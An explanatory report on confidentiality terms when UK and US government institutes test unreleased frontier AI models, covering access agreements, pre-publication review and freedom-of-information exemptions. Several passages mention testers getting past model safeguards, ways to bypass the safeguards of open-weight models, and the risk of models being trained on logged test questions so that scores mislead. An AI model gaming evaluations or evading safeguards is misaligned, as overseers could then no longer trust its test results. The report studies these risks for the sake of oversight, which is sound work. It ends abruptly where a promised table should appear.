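# Confidentiality terms when government institutes test unreleased AI models

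## Who tests unreleased models, and what each side wants kept secret

In a pre-deployment test, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States run these tests on some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They also test the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Developers take part voluntarily, under agreements with the institutes. Most of these agreements, and much of what the testers learn, are unpublished.

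The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, a small unit of the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

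### A test from access to feedback

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which looks back on the institute's first year, sets out how to test a new model, for example on whether it can break into computer systems. Staff should write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they get access, because the launch may be close by then. The developer should then give them access to the version it plans to release and to a "helpful only" version with reduced safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. UK AISI also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further itself.

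The model then attempts "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must find a hidden item in a target computer system, so that software can score the results automatically. This first round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the model does markedly better than earlier ones, specialists spend another week or two testing it by hand, and a large improvement can prompt several weeks of expert work. UK AISI described this staged process as an ideal it was working towards, so actual tests may well have followed it only loosely. The institute talks with the developer's engineers throughout and reports to the company before launch, while there is still time to strengthen the safeguards.

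Feedback of this kind has had visible results at least once. The trade outlet CyberScoop reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its work with the US unit's parent agency had exposed two novel vulnerabilities.

### Two institutes without the power to compel

Government testing of unreleased models dates back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The independent Ada Lovelace Institute's assessment *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the British institute access to their latest models before release. On the summit's second day, ten countries and the European Union joined a group of companies, including Meta, Amazon Web Services and xAI, in a statement on testing. China had signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the statement on testing.

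The UK government's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), uses noncommittal language. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests before and after deployment, and governments "will plan" to collaborate and to share results with other countries where a model will be deployed. No company committed in the statement to hand over any particular model. The UK government's press release described the outcome as a move away from leaving the judgement of safety solely to companies. That is a fair description of who would examine the models, but less so of who would decide whether to release them, because companies kept that decision.

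The UK launched its institute at the summit "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The same document states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. President Biden created the US institute by executive order that year. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep", and they signed a partnership in April 2024. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing, shared research, staff exchanges and shared access to models. Shared access can expose one company's secrets to two governments. By November 2024 the institutes had run "several joint testing exercises", according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety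 Institute reflects on its first year*.

Both bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and tied it more closely to defence and policing. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments the institute had published a year earlier on class and sex bias in models' career advice.

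The American change came on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* recounts, and gave CAISI a list of duties centred on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The next renaming followed an executive order of late September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", an order described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The duties hardly moved. The official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word with "SI" for "AI". (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the unit's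 parent agency.)

UK AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart, are now very unequal. UK AISI sits in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) by the Associated Press (AP). Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The AP also found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, although assessments of Chinese models still appeared in July 2026, including the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

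Neither the British nor the American institute can block a release. The British institute's founding paper explicitly disclaims that role. For the American institute, the conclusion comes from its list of duties, which provides for "voluntary agreements" with developers and includes no power to approve or stop a model. Once a model is on sale, an institute can test it as other customers might, and in April 2024 UK AISI ran a set of tests on models that were already public. The developer's consent matters most before launch, when the institute needs the developer to give it access and probably to provide a version with reduced safeguards too. The institute therefore has to offer terms the company will accept, and promising to keep the company's secrets is an obvious way to do that.

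### Reasons for secrecy, and how long they last

Information is confidential when people have agreed to keep it private, and they can agree to release it. It is classified when the law restricts it to people with government clearance, regardless of what a company has agreed to. An unpublished finding is one that has not been made public, whether because it is confidential or classified or because nobody has written it up.

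It can be difficult to tell from outside whether an institute's silence is required or chosen, as an early British test shows. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair confirmed that his staff had tested a frontier model before its deployment, but did not name the model or its developer. The report leaves open whether an agreement required him to withhold the names or the institute preferred to.

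Testing an unreleased model can expose the developer's trade secrets and launch plans. UK AISI has written of its "privileged access" to the way companies develop their models, and even knowing that a company has a model in testing could help a rival time its own release. So UK AISI uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-deployment exercise, and limits each group of staff to a named list of people who need to know. A launch date is secret only until launch, but a training method keeps its value until competitors work it out or the developer moves on to something better, which may be years later. The risk is greater because the institute tests several competitors' models and could in principle carry knowledge from one to another.

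The institute wants to keep its test questions secret from the developer. The model runs on the developer's computers, where the company can ordinarily record what testers type. If the recorded questions end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on the test, and the score would no longer measure its ability. A developer could also train a model to refuse those questions but still answer similar ones. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives the risk of manipulation as the reason for keeping the details of the institute's methods confidential. The institute has since argued for guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

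The same 2024 paper reports a result that depends on this kind of secrecy. Language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. That increase is striking unless the models had already seen the questions, in which case it means almost nothing. This reason for withholding a test ends when the institute retires it, perhaps because every new model passes. It also doesn't apply to the software that runs the tests, and UK AISI has published its own, Inspect, for anyone to use.

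**Findings that would help an attacker.** Before the Bletchley summit, UK AISI and the company Faculty AI tried to get past the safeguards of existing models. Basic prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Publishing these results warns the public without helping attackers much, but including a working prompt would show them how to bypass the safeguards.

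How long such a finding stays dangerous depends on whether and how quickly the flaw can be fixed. If the developer can fix it on its own servers, the need for secrecy may end within days, and an account of the flaw can then help others avoid it. A method that works on many companies' models stays dangerous after one company fixes its own. Findings about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, stay dangerous even longer. NIST (2026) noted in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that users who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards. Some findings stay dangerous even after every model involved has gone out of service, such as a missing step in making a weapon that a test draws out.

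**State secrets.** A realistic test requires information about who might misuse a model and how, and some of that information comes from intelligence work. UK AISI says that detailed risk modelling often requires "highly sensitive information" about paths to harm and threat actors. The founding paper of 2023 claimed that only governments can run tests related to national security, because only they have the knowledge. A task modelled on the methods of a known hostile group, for example, could reveal what the state knows about the group, even if the model failed the task.

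The American unit formally leads only "unclassified evaluations", but its duties also include working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. Classified information stays secret until the government declassifies it, even if the model has launched or the developer permits publication.

**Frank discussion.** UK AISI wants regular talks with the people at a company who know the model best, and wants to see the company's internal test results. Engineers are more likely to say that a safeguard is weak, or that an internal test went badly, if they don't expect the remark to appear in a newspaper. The institute's staff also need to be able to raise suspicions that may prove wrong. This is the least tangible reason for confidentiality and the hardest to set an end date for. Part of the need ends once the company has made its release decision and the draft findings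 are final. But the same people will meet again over the next model, and either side could argue that disclosing the last conversation would make the next one less frank. Accepted in full, that argument would justify keeping the conversations secret forever, which is a good reason to be wary of it.

These secrets are difficult to handle in practice because one document can contain several of them. For example, the transcript of a successful attack on an unreleased model reveals that the model exists, contains the institute's question, shows a method that defeats the safeguards, and may include a scenario that draws on intelligence. Only the model's existence stops being secret on launch day. A rule that keeps the whole transcript confidential until launch would therefore release too much, but permanent confidentiality would withhold facts that nobody has a reason to hide any longer, such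 as the date of the test or the number of attempts the attack took.

### Three audiences for one result

A finding can go to the developer, the government and the public, and each has a different use for it. The developer needs enough detail to fix a fault before launch, but it may not receive everything. UK AISI wants to give companies enough information to make its results credible and useful "without revealing our full testing methodology". At the time it wrote this, it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security.

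The government needs to know what the models make possible so that it can prepare. In Britain, the institute was to share its findings with the rest of government, including a central unit for AI risk, and with other countries where this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately". Ministers don't need the prompts or the scoring code, but they may need intelligence background that the developer doesn't have.

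The public has less claim to operational detail than the other two parties, but the greatest need for some basis for trusting them. In 2024 UK AISI promised the public "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It has done this partly through its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends, which combined results from two years of testing. Readers can learn from such a digest where the technology is heading, but it is a poor way to find out whether a company fixed a particular fault before releasing a model. The institute's founding paper of 2023 said that it would "appropriately share" its findings with all these audiences, a phrase that leaves open how much each of them gets and who decides.

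## What the access agreements say

An access agreement is the document under which a developer lets an institute test a model. It is the obvious place to settle who sees each finding and who decides what the public learns. Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published one that sets detailed terms for testing an unreleased model. The public sources are two American press releases, three short British memoranda on wider cooperation, and remarks by officials and companies. The press releases describe the agreements without reproducing them, so the agreements may contain terms that the releases don't mention.

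### The public record

The American agreements began as memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written statements of what two parties intend to do together and often have no legal force. On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum established a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks.

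On 5 May 2026 the same unit, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also said that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST later removed the announcement from its website, but a newswire copy survives.

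The institute's 2024 announcement mentioned "potential safety improvements" and working closely with its British partner. The 2026 announcement concerns national security, provides for testing in classified environments and does not mention Britain. A new administration would probably have worded its press release differently even if the agreements had stayed the same, so these differences don't show what the parties renegotiated. Both versions of the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what either company gained or gave up.

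Britain has published more text, but little of it concerns testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then UK AISI's parent department, signed memoranda with three developers in 2025, and much of their content is about public services, scientific research and data centres. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties undertake to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which is vaguer still, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. The most specific promise is Google DeepMind's, to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google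 DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

All three memoranda are voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning they don't affect any that exist. Lawyers use that phrase as a routine precaution, so it doesn't prove that there are such agreements. Still, UK AISI may well have separate contracts with these companies that cover testing, since it would be surprising if a company handed over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed on the basis of a sentence about collaboration.

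In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. The minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the "full details of these agreements" were on the government's website. The memoranda there contain no measurable commitment on testing, such as a number of models, a minimum period of access or a promise to publish.

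Neither country appears to have released an access agreement under freedom of information law, but other contracts with the same companies have come out this way. The Intercept (2026) sued for records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those are military contracts for buying a product, so they are weak evidence of the terms for testing one.

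A more recent request, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), comes closer. It asks for the complete text of the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. The White House said in August 2026 that it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose the contents or the companies. One critic told Fortune (2026) that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". The request does not name CAISI's own agreements with developers, so those might stay unpublished even if it fully succeeds.

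### Which model, and how early

An agreement has to define what the developer hands over. The 2024 announcement covers "major new models", but there is no public definition of "major". Companies often release upgrades between numbered versions, and someone has to decide whether an upgrade that adds web browsing tools, for example, counts as a new model. UK AISI has argued that such changes can justify another test, even after release. The American agreements allow testing after release, but it is unclear whether any particular change obliges a company to offer it.

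Which version of a model testers receive matters as much as which model they test. According to NIST, by 2026 developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that some tests went ahead without such a version. The term "priority technical access" in the British memorandum with Google DeepMind is also unclear. It could mean access to the reduced-safeguard version and permission to train the model further, or it could mean early access to the product that customers will get. "Priority" may mean ahead of customers or only ahead of other outside testers.

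The parties have also described the timing differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" in a statement carried by SC Media. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the institute would test models "before widespread deployment", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). If a company gave a model to fifty selected customers, then let the institute test it, and then opened it to everyone, the testing would satisfy Clark's wording but arguably not Altman's. The difference may be accidental, since neither man was drafting a contract, but an agreement would have to specify which timing applies.

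A company's engineers can start relying on a model before any customer sees it, and the model can do damage during that time. Fortune interpreted one part of the unpublished 2026 framework as limiting staff use of a model while the government evaluates it. The public descriptions of the 2024 and 2026 agreements don't mention internal use.

No published text guarantees the institute enough time to test. UK AISI's fuller tests take weeks, and a developer may finish the final version only shortly before launch. UK AISI has considered running most of its tests on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the company will release. An agreement would then need to define "similar enough", which the institute calls an open scientific question. Without a definition, a company could make a late change that increased the model's abilities and still describe the model as tested.

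A confidentiality clause that expires at launch would never expire for a model that the company abandons or keeps for its own use. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

### Permitted uses and security duties

In 2026, NIST listed purposes for the American agreements beyond finding faults, including "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". A test result could therefore influence trade or industrial policy. A developer might accept that, but it would want to know whether officials could also use the result against it.

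That concern is less theoretical than it was in 2024. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, citing its export-control powers. It lifted the controls entirely by the end of the month. Protect Democracy, which recounts these events in its request, does not claim that a CAISI test prompted the order. But a company negotiating an access agreement now has good reason to ask for limits on information sharing between the testers and the officials who enforce export rules. It is not publicly known whether the current agreements include such limits.

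The British memorandum with Google DeepMind provides that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for government work. This also protects its rivals, who might otherwise suspect that the company had earned goodwill elsewhere in government by giving UK AISI early access.

Developers might also misuse an institute's findings, for instance by advertising a model as government-approved. UK AISI's 2024 policy gives them little basis for that claim, because the institute offers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and does not aim to designate any system as "safe". But a policy statement doesn't bind companies, and the published memoranda contain no rule on how developers may describe a test.

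UK AISI says it follows the government's existing procedures for commercially sensitive information, adds security measures of its own, and regularly has its systems tested for weaknesses. The institute could change these practices. A contractual duty would give the developer some remedy after a leak, and perhaps a right to inspect the security arrangements beforehand, but no published text includes either. The data clauses in the Google DeepMind memorandum cover privacy law and personal data, not the protection of an unreleased model.

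Developers should also owe security duties to the institutes that test their models. UK AISI wants a guarantee against logging, but none of the three British memoranda contains one, and the American announcements don't mention one.

### Other readers in government and abroad

In the United States, a developer's secrets may reach people well beyond the small unit that signed the access agreement. NIST wrote that "evaluators from across government" may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes. A separate memorandum between the Commerce and Energy departments, published by the Department of Energy (2024), allows NIST, the two departments and the national laboratories to exchange information as needed for their joint work on AI. The laboratories include those of the agency responsible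 for nuclear weapons, whose expertise is useful for judging whether a model could help build one. The developer would presumably want every recipient to accept the same restrictions as the unit that signed.

Less detail is available about Britain. According to Narayan, UK AISI works with "the national security community and government experts", but he did not say what they receive. The institute also uses private contractors and research groups. By February 2024 it had partnered with 22 organisations, including the security company Trail of Bits and the non-profit METR, which measures what AI agents can do. If an agreement let only "the institute" see a model, it would be unclear whether these partners could see it too.

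The terms for international sharing are less clear. The 2024 American announcement promised that US AISI would prepare its feedback "in close collaboration" with UK AISI, which would be difficult without showing the British testers something about the model. A later technology agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, provides for the institutes to exchange staff and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. Britain also has a memorandum with Australia. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks. That could include general lessons, such as which kinds of test work well, or one company's scores. The published wording does not show whether the developer must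 agree before its results are shared abroad.

### Feedback without a duty to act

Feedback to the developer is the part of the arrangement that has the best evidence. The American institute announced it as a plan in 2024, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had "addressed dozens of such issues" found with UK AISI's help before they released models. This is stronger evidence than a promise because it describes repairs already made. However, the minister did not say how many faults were found in total or how severe they were, so the statement does not show what share was fixed.

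No published term requires a developer to fix the faults an institute finds, delay a launch or explain why it left a fault unfixed. The American phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that developers have no such duty in the United States.

Companies are evidently allowed to discuss the feedback in at least some cases. In September 2025, NIST referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security improvements that followed CAISI's tests. It is unclear whether CAISI could have published the same details if the companies had preferred to keep them private.

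### Comment, deletion and veto

Pre-publication review lets a developer read a tester's report before release and ask for changes or deletions. No published agreement grants or rules out this right for either institute's reports. UK AISI's restrictions on what it publishes cover proprietary information, which requires someone to judge what is proprietary. The developer is best placed to know but also has the most to gain from a broad definition.

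These restrictions can cover even the fact that a test took place. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. Narayan, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results "where possible". He did not say that a contract prevented him from answering, so the refusal could equally be the government's own choice.

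Review can take several forms, which differ in who has the last word:

- **A right to comment** lets the developer point out errors and argue for changes, while the tester decides. This is often worth having. An engineer may notice that a low score came from a broken connection and not from any weakness in the model. The danger is delay: if the tester must wait for comments and the agreement sets no deadline, a slow reply can hold up the report until after launch, when it is less useful to people deciding whether to adopt the model.
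- **A right to delete** lets the developer remove particular material but not stop the rest. Its effect depends on the definition of what may go. If the clause covers only trade secrets and working attack methods, readers lose little. If it covers all "non-public information", it could extend to any score that the company has not already published.
- **A right to veto** lets the developer stop the report altogether. If the agreement also keeps the test itself secret, the public won't know that there was anything to stop.

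Deletions can make a report misleading even if every remaining sentence is true. For example, a model might complete 14 of 20 hacking tasks with its safeguards off and 3 of 20 with them on. If the developer removes the first figure as confidential, readers will conclude that the model is bad at hacking, when in fact it is good at hacking and the risk depends on how long the safeguards hold. Marking each deletion would at least warn readers that something is missing.

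A veto distorts the whole set of published reports. If an institute tests ten models, finds serious problems in three, and those three developers block publication, the public sees only the seven reassuring reports. Each may be accurate, but together they suggest that serious problems don't occur. A veto can also change what gets published even if no developer uses it, because testers who need approval have a reason to leave contentious passages out of their drafts.

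Private testers have to negotiate the same rights, usually with less standing than a government. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and noted that this was not true of its other published reports. Such approval amounts to a veto, even if OpenAI changed nothing. Disclosing the veto doesn't remove it, but lets readers take it into account. Testers' names are often published without their terms. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who help test models including Gemini 3, but doesn't say who could review or block their findings.

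The same announcement promises "joint reports and publications" with UK AISI as part of a wider research partnership. Joint authorship is normal in research, but it ordinarily lets either author block publication. It is therefore better suited to a study of methods than to an assessment of one author's product.

An institute can also be cautious when no clause requires it, because a company that dislikes one report can decide not to hand over its next model. A right only to comment on a report may therefore give a company more influence than the wording suggests. The best protection against this is probably for the institute to have enough companies taking part that losing one would not seriously harm its work.

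### Ownership and exit

A test produces a report, transcripts of what the model did, the institute's tasks and scoring rules, and sometimes an altered model. UK AISI has warned that testers' work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received, for instance if they train a model further to test the limits of its abilities. No published agreement assigns ownership of any of these outputs. A developer would presumably insist on owning an altered copy of its model, while the institute would want to keep the transcripts to compare successive generations of models.

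The institute could own its report and still be obliged to the developer to keep the facts in it secret. CAISI has signed at least one agreement of a more formal type, a research and development agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, which NIST lists among the unit's work. Agreements of this type normally settle who owns inventions, but a memorandum that covers only access might not deal with ownership.

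The agreements also contain few rules on leaving. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda have no end date, and none of the three sets a notice period. Since they aren't binding, either side can probably stop cooperating when it likes. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that Narayan had defended the voluntary system while declining to rule out legislation. In the United States, the parties renegotiated the 2024 memoranda, which shows that the terms can change partway through.

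An institute that has tested three of a company's models will hold transcripts, draft findings and perhaps unresolved warnings about a product still on sale. If the company withdraws, the access agreement should determine whether the institute must delete that material, whether it may still warn other agencies, and whether the duty of secrecy continues. No current agreement's terms on these points are publicly known.

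The table separates wording in published memoranda from statements by the parties.

| Term | In a published memorandum | Stated by a party | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and timing | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI to Google DeepMind's frontier models | US access before and after release; developers "frequently" supply reduced-safeguard versions (NIST) | Which versions a developer must supply, and for how long |
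| Permitted uses | No advantage or disadvantage for Google DeepMind in UK government purchasing | US uses include product improvement and understanding international competition | Whether US enforcement officials may use results |
| Security duties | Privacy-law duties in the Google DeepMind memorandum | UK AISI follows government procedures and adds its own | Remedies after a leak; any promise not to log tests |
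| Sharing in government and abroad | Exchange between US Commerce, Energy and the national laboratories | Evaluators from across the US government may take part | Whether a developer must consent before its results go abroad |
| Feedback to the developer | General UK commitments to work together on reducing risks | OpenAI and Anthropic fixed "dozens" of issues before release (Narayan) | How many faults remained; any duty to respond |
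| Pre-publication review | No term in the three UK memoranda | UK AISI publishes a selection of results | Whether developers may comment, delete or veto |
| Ownership of findings | No term in the three UK memoranda | Google DeepMind plans joint publications with UK AISI | Who owns reports, transcripts and altered models |
| Exit | 36 months for Google DeepMind; no end date for Anthropic or OpenAI | CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements | Notice periods; what happens to data and secrecy afterwards |

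## What the law lets an institute withhold

An access agreement can promise a developer confidentiality, but it can't override the law on public access to government records. The American and British institutes both belong to bodies that must answer freedom of information requests, which almost anyone can make. Officials can refuse a request only on grounds set by statute. In both countries, a promise of confidentiality can help establish such a ground but isn't one by itself.

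### The American exemptions

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. An agency normally has 20 working days to decide. Protect Democracy reminded officials in its August 2026 request that they may withhold information only if releasing it would do harm or another law forbids it. They must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from what they withhold. The exemptions that matter most for model testing apply whether or not the public would benefit from seeing the record.

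Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. According to NIST, the American agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments, so this exemption may now cover more of the record than it did in 2024. But a score from such testing is classified only if an official with the authority to classify decides that its release could damage national security.

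Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that is confidential and "obtained from a person", which includes a company. Courts used to generally require evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm, at least when the government had compelled a company to supply the information. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, in a case about individual grocery shops' food stamp takings, overturning more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* summarises the 6–3 decision as holding that information is confidential when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, in a partial dissent that two colleagues joined,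 would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

The promise in an access agreement therefore matters legally, because it can supply the assurance. The Court left open whether an assurance is always necessary. That uncertainty comes from the words "at least where", which open the holding quoted in the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*.

It is harder to say whether a test score was "obtained from a person," as Exemption 4 requires. A developer's account of its training method plainly comes from the developer, but the institute produces the score itself. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the Federal Reserve use Exemption 4 to withhold details of loans its own banks had made, because the borrowers hadn't supplied those details. A journalist could argue the same about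 test results. The government could reply that a score reveals a confidential property of the company's product, and courts have protected agency documents that would expose what a company had supplied. No court appears to have decided the question for a test of an AI model.

### When officials may not release

FOIA exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act removes much of that choice for business secrets. Under the Act, a federal employee commits a crime by disclosing, without legal authority, trade secrets or a broad range of other confidential business information learned on the job. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must be fired. Prosecutions are rare, but an official has little to gain by publishing a paragraph that might break the law.

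The federal appeals court in Washington has held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. If a developer's information falls under that exemption, CAISI normally can't choose to release it unless the developer consents or another law authorises the release. The government can also argue that it needn't show that releasing such information would cause harm, because the Act already forbids it.

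A company can't sue an official under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to block a release, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn companies before releasing material that might be confidential, so that the companies can object. A developer therefore has some influence over a FOIA release even if its access agreement grants no right of review. The Act is less useful against outside contractors, because most of them aren't federal employees, so the agency has to bind them by contract.

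Federal laboratories can protect more information by signing a cooperative research and development agreement with an outside partner, under a separate statute. That statute forbids disclosure of the partner's confidential business information. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work that would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. This largely closes the gap over scores, because protection no longer depends on who produced them. The laboratory can withhold these results for up to five years, which would be longer than the commercial life of most models.

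NIST called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, which suggests that they lacked this extra protection, though the renegotiated versions might have it. A change of agreement type would be easy to miss in a press release, but it could mean that a journalist waits five years to see a score instead of one.

### Drafts and internal advice

Exemption 5 protects the government's internal deliberations, such as a tester's recommendation to delay a report or a lawyer's advice on it. It doesn't normally cover plain facts that officials can separate from the advice, and the protection for deliberations ends after 25 years.

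The government can withhold drafts even when they contain the most interesting finding. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), wildlife officials had drafted opinions that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water would endanger protected species. The Environmental Protection Agency changed the rule, and the final opinion found no such danger. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the drafts. By analogy, if CAISI drafted a warning and the developer then strengthened its safeguards, the public might see only the reassuring final version.

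Sending the draft to the developer would make it harder for CAISI to describe the exchange as internal. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) that Exemption 5 didn't cover letters from outsiders who were pursuing their own interests with the agency. A developer asking for changes to a report on its own product looks like such an outsider. Its comments might still qualify under Exemption 4.

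### The British exemptions

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two types of exemption. If an absolute exemption applies, a public authority can refuse a request without any further test under the Act. If a qualified exemption applies, the authority can refuse only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

Section 24, on national security, is a qualified exemption. The authority must show that it needs the exemption to safeguard national security, and a minister can sign a certificate to that effect. Section 23 is an absolute exemption for information that comes from, or relates to, the intelligence agencies and certain other security bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies, so its contribution to a test scenario would probably fall under section 23.

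Section 41 covers information that the authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. The exemption is absolute, but the law of confidence has its own public interest defence. The authority therefore still weighs the public interest, but it starts by assuming that it should keep the confidence unless someone shows why the public interest justifies breaking it. Marking a document "confidential" isn't enough if the contents are trivial or already public.

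As in the United States, the exemption doesn't clearly cover the institute's own results, because nobody gave them to it. It may not cover the access agreement either. In a 2006 case about the airline Ryanair's deal with Derry City Council, the Information Tribunal held that a negotiated contract wasn't information that one party had obtained from the other. If that reasoning applies to an access agreement, UK AISI couldn't use section 41 to withhold the whole document, although technical details that the developer supplied might still qualify.

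For results and contracts, UK AISI would more likely rely on section 43, a qualified exemption for trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests, including the authority's own. Section 36, which covers harm to the conduct of public affairs, would also be a qualified exemption for UK AISI. It could cover frank talks with developers, but only if a minister or other designated person gives a reasonable opinion that disclosure would cause harm. Two other qualified exemptions protect information the authority already plans to publish (section 22) and unfinished research due to lead to a published report (section 22A).

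The public interest test doesn't guarantee disclosure. Requesters can complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but DSIT, UK AISI's former parent department, won two relevant cases late in 2025, though neither concerned UK AISI. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner rejected a complaint about DSIT's use of sections 36 and 43 to withhold details of ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) rejected a complaint about section 24 and records relating to the 2024 general election, although DSIT released more information during that investigation.

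### One report, requested twice

Suppose a journalist asks each institute for its full report on a named model a month before launch and again a year after launch. Each institute tested the model under a memorandum, and the developer mentioned the test in its system card, the report it published with the model. The table gives the most likely grounds for refusal. The outcomes are inferences from the statutes and cases, since no court has ruled on such a request.

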